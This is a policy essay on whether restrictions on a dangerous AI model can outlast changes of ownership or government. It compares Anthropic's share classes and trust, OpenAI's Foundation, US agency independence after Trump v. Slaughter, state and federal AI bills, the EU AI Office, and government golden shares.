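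But the founders own billions of dollars in ordinary shares, and employees of a technology company usually own some too, so the people who can set aside the disinterested trustees have a strong interest in the share price. Requiring both groups to agree gives some protection, particularly while many employees are people who joined because of the company's stated mission. That protection would weaken after a few years of hiring people who joined for other reasons.

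### The founders' share

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and only Class A is for sale to the public.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
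| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The single Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The share lets the LLC decide almost everything put to a general shareholder vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Selling more Class A stock does not dilute this voting power. Any four of the seven members can direct the LLC's vote (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

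If the founders cannot form a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, they contribute 0.6 × 49.9% of the total vote and the founders' share contributes 0.6 × 50.1%, which adds up to 60%. When the founders split, the other shareholders therefore decide, although the founders still vote the Class A shares they own.

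Those seven holdings of 240 million shares total 1.68 billion, about a tenth of the roughly 17 billion shares that Lichtenberg's figures imply. Once the founders have given away 80% of their equity, they will hold about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general vote. A founder could give away 98% and still have a say. Giving away equity would bring the founders closer to the position of the trustees, because they would keep power over the company but have less to gain from a higher share price, though a fifth of $21.3 billion is still a large fortune.

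The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founders may name successors in confidential, ranked lists. Outsiders who want to know how the company will treat dangerous capabilities in ten years therefore cannot look up who is next in line.

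### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a commercial subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation holds Class N shares in the company, which let it appoint and remove every director. Anthropic uses the same name for a different kind of share, held by Amazon and Google, that carries a financial interest but no vote.

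The restructuring needed the goodwill of two state attorneys general. A state's attorney general supervises charities and can go to court to protect their assets, and the nonprofit had its legal home in Delaware and its headquarters in California. Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement that she would not object, and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. In return OpenAI accepted several conditions:

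- The Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, up to halting the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
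- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes the company's.
- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The mission-only duty is stricter than the balancing the law requires of public benefit corporations. Under the agreement, a director who thinks a wider release of GPT-6 Cyber would be dangerous may not approve it on the grounds that it would earn a lot of money. But somebody has to decide which questions concern safety. A board could present the same release as a matter of pricing or market access, and then the ordinary balancing would apply. The duty's strength also depends on the mission's wording. OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, though Fried thinks the change is unimportant as long as the attorneys general insist on safety anyway.

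OpenAI's committee can halt a release itself, a power Anthropic's trust lacks. An Anthropic trustee who objects to a release must persuade the directors or replace them, which could take weeks. OpenAI's committee does not have to show that the model crossed a threshold, so weakening the safety framework would not remove its power to halt a release.

The committee is part of the Foundation, however, and Gioino reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. The October 2025 terms required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who are not on that board, including Kolter, but two directors cannot outvote the rest. In practice, the Foundation's overseers are largely the company's own directors, so the Foundation's consent adds little to theirs. According to Fried, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, selected the current board, and it is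 no more constrained than the board that dismissed him in 2023 and soon took him back.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are more independent, and they have a legal interest in holding OpenAI to its terms. Anthropic has no public official in that role. But the attorneys general can also agree to relax the terms, and Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to do so should its structure hold down the price at a future stock market listing. Voters elect the attorney general in both states, so a change of government could weaken this protection against a change of owner. Having two attorneys general chosen by different electorates reduces that risk, although the two states often vote alike.

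### A hostile bid

Suppose a rival offers Anthropic's shareholders 30% more than the market price and the board refuses. The rival could buy every Class A share. It could also buy out Amazon, which held 14.6% of the stock after the listing, and Google, which held 13.4%, since their Class N shares generally turn into Class A when they pass to an unaffiliated buyer. It would still have no more than 49.9% of the general vote. If the founders fell out and the Class F share followed the Class A vote, the rival could take three board seats, but the trust's four directors would remain. Delaware law normally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger, so the rival could not complete the purchase without those four directors.

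Share classes offer no such protection against creditors. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year from September. Some suppliers are also lenders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the chip company Broadcom finances Anthropic's chip rental. Anthropic is in no immediate danger, having raised about $117 billion after costs in November. Zinner also cautions that suppliers with contractual rights have not necessarily used them to apply pressure. But if Anthropic became insolvent, a court could approve a sale of its assets, including the model weights, to pay its lenders, and the founders' 50.1% would not let them choose the buyer.

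A hostile bidder could buy every share of OpenAI except the Foundation's and still need the Foundation's support to appoint any director. Elon Musk and a group of investors tried something similar in February 2025, before the restructuring, by offering $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, but the board rejected the offer.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, though, the Foundation has a financial stake in the company it controls. In the restructuring it received about 26% of a company valued at $500 billion, a stake worth $130 billion. A bid at a 30% premium would have added $39 billion, all of it for charitable work. Directors could not keep any of the money themselves, but a conscientious director might conclude that spending $39 billion on medical research would do more good than keeping control of an AI company. Anthropic's trust will not face that choice because it owns nothing of value.

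### The founders' departure

If Anthropic's founders left gradually, their control would become more concentrated before it ended. A majority of the continuing founders directs how the Class F share votes. That majority is four people when seven founders remain, three when five remain, and two when three remain. Two people could then cast 50.1% of the general vote while owning very little of the company. If one of the last three left and nobody brought the number back to three within 90 days, the share would lapse.

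From then on, the holders of Class A stock would elect three directors and vote on mergers. The trust would still elect four, and its right to do so does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that stage. It would also become the main obstacle to a sale. Its trustees, five at most, might never have had to resist anyone, because the founders' votes had protected the company until then. The trustees might do well to use their powers on smaller matters beforehand, if only so that directors get used to it.

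OpenAI's formal structure does not depend on a founder's vote, so Altman's departure would not change who holds legal power. But his influence might persist, because the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and if they owe their seats to him they may pick people with similar views. That influence would fade over several rounds of appointments, and the board could then drift towards caution as easily as away from it.

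### A board that wants to sell

A sale that the company's own directors support is harder to resist than an outsider's unwelcome bid. If Anthropic's board favoured a sale, the trust could remove its four appointees and elect others, and the founders could vote the merger down. The structure's main achievement is that a friendly sale would normally have to satisfy both groups, whose interests differ. This protection fails if the founders want to sell and the employees join them in overruling the trust. It also fails if the trustees believe a buyer's promise to keep Mythos restricted, because after the sale they may have no share with which to enforce it.

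A board might instead license the model to another company without changing who owns Anthropic. Shareholders do not normally vote on a licence unless it amounts to selling substantially all of a company's assets, so the founders might never get to use their 50.1%. The trust's right to advance notice would matter most in such a case, but only if its directors held a majority at the time, so an empty seat like the one in the summer of 2026 could decide the outcome.

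Most members of OpenAI's company board also run the Foundation. If they wanted to sell the company, the Foundation could dismiss them, but they would have to vote for their own dismissal. The main check would come from the attorneys general, who could challenge the sale as a misuse of charitable assets or demand that the buyer accept the October 2025 terms. Attorneys general know more about whether a charity received a fair price than about whether a buyer can safely run a model that finds unknown software flaws. The Safety and Security Committee could supply that knowledge, but its power covers the release of models, and the company could be sold without releasing one.

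### Evidence from foundation-owned firms

Denmark has long had many companies controlled by foundations, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Typically a founder gave a controlling stake to a foundation, which cannot have shareholders and must follow its charter. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied these firms for decades. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), he and his colleagues Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn found that foundation ownership was much more stable than other kinds. The firms also replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. The figures usually cited from this research give a foundation-owned firm about a 60% chance of surviving 40 years, against about 10% for other firms.

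If the risk of failure were constant over time, those chances would correspond to losing about 1.3% of foundation-owned firms a year and 5.6% of the others. Ownership may not be the cause of this large gap. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after decades of success, when it has a strong brand and money to spare, so comparing foundation-owned firms with all others means comparing proven companies with a group that includes many young and fragile ones.

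Selection alone could make foundation-owned firms survive far more often than firms in general, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one firm in ten is strong and has a 60% chance of lasting 40 years whoever owns it, while each of the others has a 4.5% chance. The survival rate across all firms is then 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 4.5%, or about 10%. If only the founders of strong firms set up foundations, foundation-owned firms will have a survival rate of 60%, even though the foundations contributed nothing. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing firms of similar age, size and industry, but a founder's character and customers' loyalty do not appear in company accounts.

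The stability of ownership is the more relevant finding for an access regime, because a restriction can disappear even while the company does well. If one foundation keeps control for generations, the rules at least don't have to survive a series of new owners. Selection affects this finding less, because strong firms attract more buyers than weak ones, so a foundation that has kept a strong firm has probably refused some good offers.

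The Danish foundations, however, differ from both AI companies in ways that probably help them. They typically own a large part of the business, operate under a special law and a public supervisor, and cannot easily change their charters. OpenAI's Foundation, which owns a stake in the company and is overseen by two attorneys general, resembles them more than Anthropic's trust does. But Danish brewers have not had to decide within weeks whether a new product was too dangerous to sell, as an AI company might.

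## The case for a law enforced by an independent agency

A trust or foundation restrains only one company. Anthropic's trustees have no say over OpenAI, and neither company controls the next developer to build a model like Mythos. A statute can bind every developer in the country, and it still binds a company after its owners change. If a bankruptcy court sold Anthropic's weights to pay its lenders, the buyer could ignore the trust and the safety policy, but not a federal law on who may use such a model.

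A law would also weaken companies' main argument for loosening their own rules, which is that a developer who pauses alone falls behind careless rivals. If every developer in the country must stop at the same point, those who obey lose ground only to developers abroad. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), accepts that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules and safeguards.

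Congress cannot pass a new statute for every model, so it would have to leave much of the detail to an agency. The agency would decide which test results count as dangerous, check how developers vet their users and punish violations. Enforcement would therefore depend on who runs the agency. If the president can fire those officials at will, they will tend to apply the law as the president wishes, and enforcement could change when a new president takes office.

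### The tools of independence

For more than a century Congress tried to insulate certain agencies from this pressure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deception of consumers, has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three members may belong to one party. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms and a budget that Congress does not control. The law also gave members of both bodies removal protection, meaning the president could dismiss them only for stated causes.

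| Tool | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | A new president replaces the whole leadership at once |
| Removal protection | Officials decide cases with one eye on keeping their jobs |
| Party balance | The governing party uses the agency to reward friends or punish opponents |
| Own funding | Politicians starve the agency without repealing its law |

The longer the terms of an agency's members, the more slowly an election changes the agency. If nobody leaves early, one of the Federal Reserve's seven seats falls vacant every two years, so a president fills two in a four-year term and needs a second term to appoint a majority. The FTC's five members serve seven-year terms, so a president would fill about three seats in one term (5 × 4/7 ≈ 2.9) and might reach a majority only near the end of it.

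### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct, but told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a lower court ordered her reinstatement because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling in which the Supreme Court had upheld the same protection against removal for FTC commissioners. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

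Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned from Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one president. He argued that the president needs officers to help carry out the laws, but that the power they use remains the president's. A president who could not dismiss them would be responsible for decisions he could not control. Roberts also cited the debates of 1789, when the first Congress created the first departments and, on his reading, accepted that the president could remove their heads.

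The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by finding that the FTC exercised no executive power. The 2026 majority disagreed, pointing out that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues them in federal court. An agency that licensed access to dangerous capabilities would probably do all three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's test, under which an agency exercises executive power when it executes a mandate from Congress "against private parties". Refusing a security firm's application, or fining a developer for opening a model to everyone, would meet that test.

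Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress and presidents of both parties had been creating such agencies since 1887. She also argued that other safeguards of independence lose much of their force without removal protection. A president can get around a limit on party membership by dismissing the other party's members, and can cut a seven-year term short at any time. Only two commissioners, both Republicans, remained at the FTC when the Court ruled. Sotomayor listed other agencies whose members the ruling exposes to dismissal, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

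The majority's best argument is about accountability. Roberts wrote that when one person is in charge, voters know whom to blame, and that officials shielded from the president often come to depend on Congress instead. If an access agency kept hospitals from using a model that could protect their systems, patients would reasonably want an elected politician to answer for it. But elections are too slow to correct the opposite mistake of allowing too much access, because a capability that has spread widely cannot be recalled.

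Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but noted that Congress had given these agencies power to write rules and decide disputes while believing that the president would not control them, and now he does. Taking that power back would probably require a two-thirds vote in both houses, since a president is likely to veto a bill that reduces his own authority. The same would apply to an AI agency, so legislators would have to consider what the president they trust least could do with it.

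Gorsuch also wants courts to enforce limits on how much lawmaking power Congress may give agencies. *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, predicts that his opinion will encourage challenges to broad grants of power. A statute that simply told an agency to restrict unsafe models would invite such a challenge. A statute that defined the dangerous capabilities itself would be safer in court and harder for an administration to reinterpret, but Congress would have to update it as models changed.

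### Trump v. Cook and the questions left open

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). By five votes to four, it left in place an order that kept Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, in office while her case continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111-year history.

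Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816. The president could not control the banks' directors, because the founders feared political manipulation of money. The majority held that the Federal Reserve follows in that tradition and that its governors may therefore keep their removal protection. Before being removed, a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to respond. The alleged fault must also be serious enough to show unfitness for the job, and not just an excuse to appoint someone the president prefers.

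Although the Court upheld the principle, Cook could still be removed. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) notes that the president may try again with a proper procedure, and that lower courts have yet to decide whether the allegation would be sufficient cause. Four justices dissented, including Amy Coney Barrett, who saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

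An AI agency is unlikely to qualify for the same exception. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Federal Reserve is the only exception so far, and the justices may look for founding-era precedents when they consider others. A board that licenses access to software has no obvious precedent from that period.

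The Court did not, however, define the limits of executive power, and it repeated an older distinction between enforcing the law and gathering information for Congress. A body that only tested models and published the results might therefore keep removal protection, but one that could refuse access almost certainly could not. The Court also did not decide whether Congress may protect judges of specialised tribunals, such as the Tax Court, from removal. If it may, Congress could create a similar tribunal to hear appeals from rejected applicants. *A President Unbound*, a commentary in the California Law Review, lists the job protection of ordinary civil servants as another open question. Their protection could matter more than any commissioner's, because they would do most of the vetting.

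### An access agency built from the remaining tools

The Congressional Research Service identifies several tools Congress still has after *Slaughter*. A quorum rule stops a commission from acting when too few members are present. A supermajority rule can require the agreement of at least one member from outside the president's party. Procedural rules can require an agency to publish its evidence and consider comments before it decides. The Senate can influence whom the president nominates by refusing to confirm a nominee.

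Suppose Congress used these tools to create a five-member AI Access Commission. The statute would forbid developers from giving unvetted users any capability above certain thresholds. Staff would check the vetting under published rules, so individual applications would not need a vote. No more than three commissioners could belong to one party. The commission could tighten a rule with three votes, effective immediately. It would need four votes to loosen one, and could do so only after publishing its test results and inviting comments.

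Suppose a new president wants the restrictions gone and dismisses the two members from the other party. The three who remain cannot loosen the restrictions if the statute requires four votes out of all five seats. If it required only four-fifths of the members present, the three could act alone. To get a fourth vote, the president must nominate someone from outside his party, and the Senate must confirm that person. A Senate controlled by the opposition could refuse, but a friendly one might confirm a nominal independent who shares the president's views, which would end the protection.

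In this example, the effect of dismissing commissioners depends on what the law says happens when the commission cannot act. If the restriction stays in force until four members vote to lift it, the dismissals only keep it in force. If the law instead allowed a release whenever the commission failed to object in time, the same dismissals would end the restriction without a vote.

No voting rule can stop the president from telling the commission's remaining members and staff not to bring cases, and a developer who broke the restrictions would then face no penalty. Congress could reduce this risk by letting state attorneys general sue developers, since the president cannot dismiss them.

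If the commission took a month to publish its evidence, two months to receive comments and a month to vote, loosening a rule would take four months. That is between a third and two-thirds of the six to 12 months' lead that Anthropic expected Mythos to have. During the delay, a mistaken restriction would hurt, among others, defenders trying to fix their own systems.

Vacancies would cause further delay. If each seat were empty a fifth of the time, independently of the others, at least four of the five would be filled only 74% of the time. The commission would therefore be unable to loosen a rule about a quarter of the time, even if its members agreed on everything. At least three seats would be filled 94% of the time, which is a good reason to let three members tighten a rule in an emergency. In practice, vacancies tend to cluster after an election or during a quarrel with the Senate, so a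 commission might work well for years and then stop for many months.

### What the state laws regulate

While Congress debated, three states passed laws on frontier models (the most capable general models). *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the laws' main terms.

| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
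|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The three laws let developers decide who may use a model. They require developers to disclose their precautions and, in Illinois, to let outsiders check them. They can still affect access indirectly. California requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a company that described its vetting of users in the framework and then abandoned it could face a penalty. But the company may change the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A new owner could therefore open a restricted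 model as long as it announced the change.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation.

After *Slaughter*, a state can still create an AI agency whose members are protected from being fired without cause, if its own constitution allows it, because the ruling interprets the president's power under the federal Constitution. California could in principle create the kind of commission that Congress no longer can. This depends on whether Congress overrides state laws (known as preemption), which most of the federal proposals would do to some extent.

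### Proposals for a federal agency

Most of the plans build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models developers volunteer. In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposes to establish CAISI permanently in law, with more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough skilled staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. Large developers would also have to undergo a yearly outside audit and protect the weights of unreleased models.

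CAISI would recommend precautions, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI's reason for this clause is sensible, since an overloaded office could otherwise delay useful products for months. But the clause would also let an administration hostile to testing switch off the requirement by leaving posts empty. Even without it, the president could replace everyone in charge, because CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior official.

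A bipartisan discussion draft in the House, the Great American AI Act, also appeared in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that its provisions on frontier models closely follow the three state laws, so it too deals mainly with disclosure and audits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the bill would give CAISI a basis in law and $300 million over three years, and set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a whole year could cost $365 million, which is only about half a percent of Anthropic's contractual payments for the year from September.

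The transparency and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If the law took effect in mid-2027, they would lapse in mid-2030, more than a year into the next presidency. Opponents could end the duties by blocking renewal, even if they lacked the votes for repeal. An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider rules that may have become useless, but it also means that the people who want to keep the rules have to win another vote.

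The draft's treatment of state law has caused the most controversy. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the central clause, which would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. The override would last three years and, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports, would not apply to laws on the use or deployment of models. A state law on who may use a dangerous capability might therefore survive, though developers would surely argue in court that it in effect regulated development. OpenAI's version would leave states less room because it would override any state law aimed at the same frontier risks.

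The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who supports the draft, described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Roll Call points out that the bill makes no distinction between federalizing state laws and preempting them. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new federal standards. This is the draft's most useful feature for keeping restrictions in force, because enforcement would not depend on one administration.

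Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but concludes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides too much state law. Some conservatives are also opposed. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, calling preemption a "non-starter".

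A House bill, H.R. 9925, followed in July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) presents it as a possible first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that went further than OpenAI would go. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

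A power to block releases comes closest to an access regime, though it covers the model as a whole rather than who may use it. It also carries the greatest risk after *Slaughter*. The officials who held it would probably serve at the president's pleasure, and if Congress had preempted state laws, no state could step in when those officials chose not to act. Preemption is easier to defend if the federal rule is strong and people other than the president's appointees can enforce it.

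The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for a federal law, but what it would contain is still unsettled. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Any bill still needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. He has little reason to sign a bill that limits his own power, so supporters of supermajority rules or state enforcement may have to offer something in return, most likely preemption of state AI laws.

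### An agency beyond the president's reach

The European Union's AI Office shows what powers a regulator can have where American removal law doesn't apply. The office is part of the European Commission, the Union's executive. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can test the most capable general models, demand documents from their developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, which none of the three American state laws allows.

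The AI Office takes direction from the Commission's political leadership, so it is not an independent agency in the American sense. But commissioners serve five-year terms, and the EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government. The European Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. An American election therefore doesn't replace anyone at the office. The Commission also negotiates trade with Washington, however, and may hesitate to restrict an American product during a tariff dispute. The office's power is also limited to the European market. It could order Anthropic to keep Mythos from unvetted users in Europe, but it could not stop a new owner from opening the model to everyone in the United States.

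## The case for a government golden share

A golden share gives the government a say inside a company, so it can block a decision before anyone carries it out, whereas a regulator usually acts after the company has broken a rule. British governments popularised golden shares in the 1980s, when they privatised state companies but wanted to keep a veto over a few matters. The United States obtained its first golden share in 2025, in the steelmaker U.S. Steel.

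### How the veto works

To create a golden share, a company amends its charter to add a class with a single share, which it issues to the government, and a clause listing the decisions that need the government's consent. The list normally includes any change to the clause itself. Someone who buys every ordinary share therefore still needs the government's consent for those decisions.

An ordinary equity stake pays dividends and carries votes in proportion to its size, so other shareholders can outvote a government that owns 5%. A golden share typically pays nothing, but it lets the government veto decisions on the listed matters even if every other shareholder supports them. It gives the government no say on other matters.

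A contract with a regulator can contain the same promises as a company's charter, but it binds only those who sign it, and the company may break it and pay the penalty. A charter limits the directors' powers, and a court can set aside a decision that exceeds them. Neither a contract nor a charter automatically binds a buyer who acquires the company's main asset but not the company. For an AI developer that asset is the model weights, so the charter would have to require the government's consent for their transfer.

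### The US Steel share

Japan's Nippon Steel completed its $14.9 billion purchase of U.S. Steel in June 2025. President Biden had blocked the deal in January, but President Trump allowed it on national security conditions that included the share. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, describes the share as "noneconomic" and perpetual. It lets the government appoint one independent director and veto several kinds of decision:

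- cutting the $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest
- changing the company's name or moving its headquarters
- closing or idling plants
- moving production or jobs abroad
- buying competing American businesses
- certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign sourcing

While Trump is president, the charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" for these decisions. Under any other president, it requires the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025). The White House replied that the share belongs to whoever is president, which does not match the text. The practical difference may be small, since the next president will appoint the heads of both departments.

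In November 2025, Trump gave the veto to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce (*Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, 2025). He also appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the same department, to the board as the "independent" director. Because Shapiro works for the government, "independent" presumably means independent of Nippon.

The government had already used the share by then, or at least threatened to. In September 2025 U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, which employed about 800 people. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use his veto, and U.S. Steel reversed the decision. The Harvard Law Review comment treats this as an exercise of the veto, but the White House statement quoted in Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025)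 credits "the threat" of a veto. U.S. Steel declined to discuss the matter. A threat can protect a plant as well as a formal veto, but it leaves no written decision for a court or the public to examine.

Granite City also shows that some protections under a perpetual share can expire. The plant's protection ends in 2027, and protection for the company's other plants ends in 2035.

The share may also have affected US Steel's wage talks in 2026. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, said in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) that the union entered the talks with some job protections it would normally have had to bargain for. He also said the share would be "a wild card" under a president who was not committed to unions. The talks ended in November with a tentative contract for more than 10,000 workers and $4.5 billion of investment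 at unionised sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026), though nobody outside the talks can tell how much the share contributed to those terms.

Stephen Heifetz, a former national security official, doubts that the share adds much. He argues in *The Nippon-U.S. Steel Deal, a Golden Share, and Magic Beans* that several of its terms are renamed versions of common conditions on foreign purchases, and that the president could have exercised such powers anyway. He may be right about the president's powers, but putting the veto in the charter makes its wording public, while the full national security agreement remains unpublished.

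### What British ministers did with their shares

When the British government privatised the carmaker Jaguar in 1984, the company's articles of association barred anyone from holding more than 15% of the shares. Until the end of 1990, the government held a special share that let it veto any change to that limit. A minister told Parliament that this was meant to protect Jaguar from unwelcome bids in its "formative years as an independent company" (Hansard, 1986).

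The share was tested in 1989, when Ford and General Motors both began building stakes in Jaguar. The trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, gave up the veto 14 months before it was due to lapse. He wanted to end the uncertainty over the company's future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain to Drop Rule That Bars Sale of Jaguar*. Ford then took Jaguar over. Ridley's party had created the share and was still in power, so the veto ended without a change of government. He told Parliament that he did not particularly like special shares, because they might force him into a choice that "could be said to be partial" (Hansard (1989)).

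Jaguar's share had an expiry date, but most of the others lasted until the government asked the company to redeem them, according to a Treasury minister (Hansard (1988)). Only ministers could remove the veto, and they could also relax a limit while keeping the share. British Aerospace first asked for a higher ceiling on foreign shareholdings in 1985, and in August 1989 Ridley raised the ceilings for it and for the engine maker Rolls-Royce (Hansard (1989)).

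### When European law allows a veto

The European Union's treaties forbid restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and a veto over who may buy a company is such a restriction. The European Court of Justice therefore had to decide when a government may keep such a veto, and it ruled on cases involving five countries in 2002 and 2003.

| Country | Companies | What the government could control | Ruling |
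|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Banks, insurers, energy and transport firms | Foreign shareholdings, any holding above 10% | Unlawful |
| France | Elf-Aquitaine (oil) | Large shareholdings, disposal of key subsidiaries' assets | Unlawful |
| Belgium | SNTC and Distrigaz (gas) | Disposal or change of use of pipelines and other strategic assets, some board decisions | Lawful |
| Spain | Repsol, Telefónica, Endesa and others | Mergers, break-ups, some asset sales | Unlawful |
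| United Kingdom | BAA (airports) | Winding-up, sale of an airport, any holding above 15% | Unlawful |

A government may restrict investment for a pressing public reason, such as keeping fuel available in a crisis, but only as far as that reason requires. The European Court of Justice accepted France's reason but rejected its golden share because investors could not know in advance when the minister would refuse approval. Spain lost partly on the same ground, and the ten-year limit on its rules did not change the outcome. The United Kingdom offered no public-interest reason and argued instead that BAA's articles were a matter of private company law. The court rejected that argument (*The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules*, 2003). The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* reported that the ruling could end golden shares in 24 other British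 companies.

In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the European Court of Justice upheld Belgium's golden shares because they were narrow. They protected the pipelines regardless of who owned the companies, and the law firm WilmerHale (2002) noted that they gave the government no right to oppose an investment in the companies or a transfer of their shares. The court also relied on the procedure. The companies did not need approval in advance, and the minister had 21 days after receiving notice to oppose a transaction. He could intervene only if the transaction threatened the country's energy policy, and he had to give formal reasons, which a court could review.

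These rulings do not bind the United States, but a French golden share in the AI developer Mistral would have to pass the same test. They are also a good guide to drafting, because a minister who must justify a veto to a judge has less room to use it for other purposes. Under the Belgian procedure, however, a transaction goes ahead if the minister does nothing for 21 days, so a government that has lost interest in the restriction can let it lapse without deciding anything. U.S. Steel, by contrast, needs written consent before it can act.

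### Public stakes in AI companies

The American debate of 2026 has mostly been about equity. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own 50% of the leading AI companies. In June Trump expressed interest in public stakes, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* In early July news organisations reported that Sam Altman had suggested to Trump and members of his cabinet that the government receive 5% of OpenAI. Under the reported plan, Anthropic, Google and Meta would give up similar stakes. A public fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund would hold all the stakes and could pay dividends to citizens. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the 5% stake in the company would have been worth $42.6 billion.

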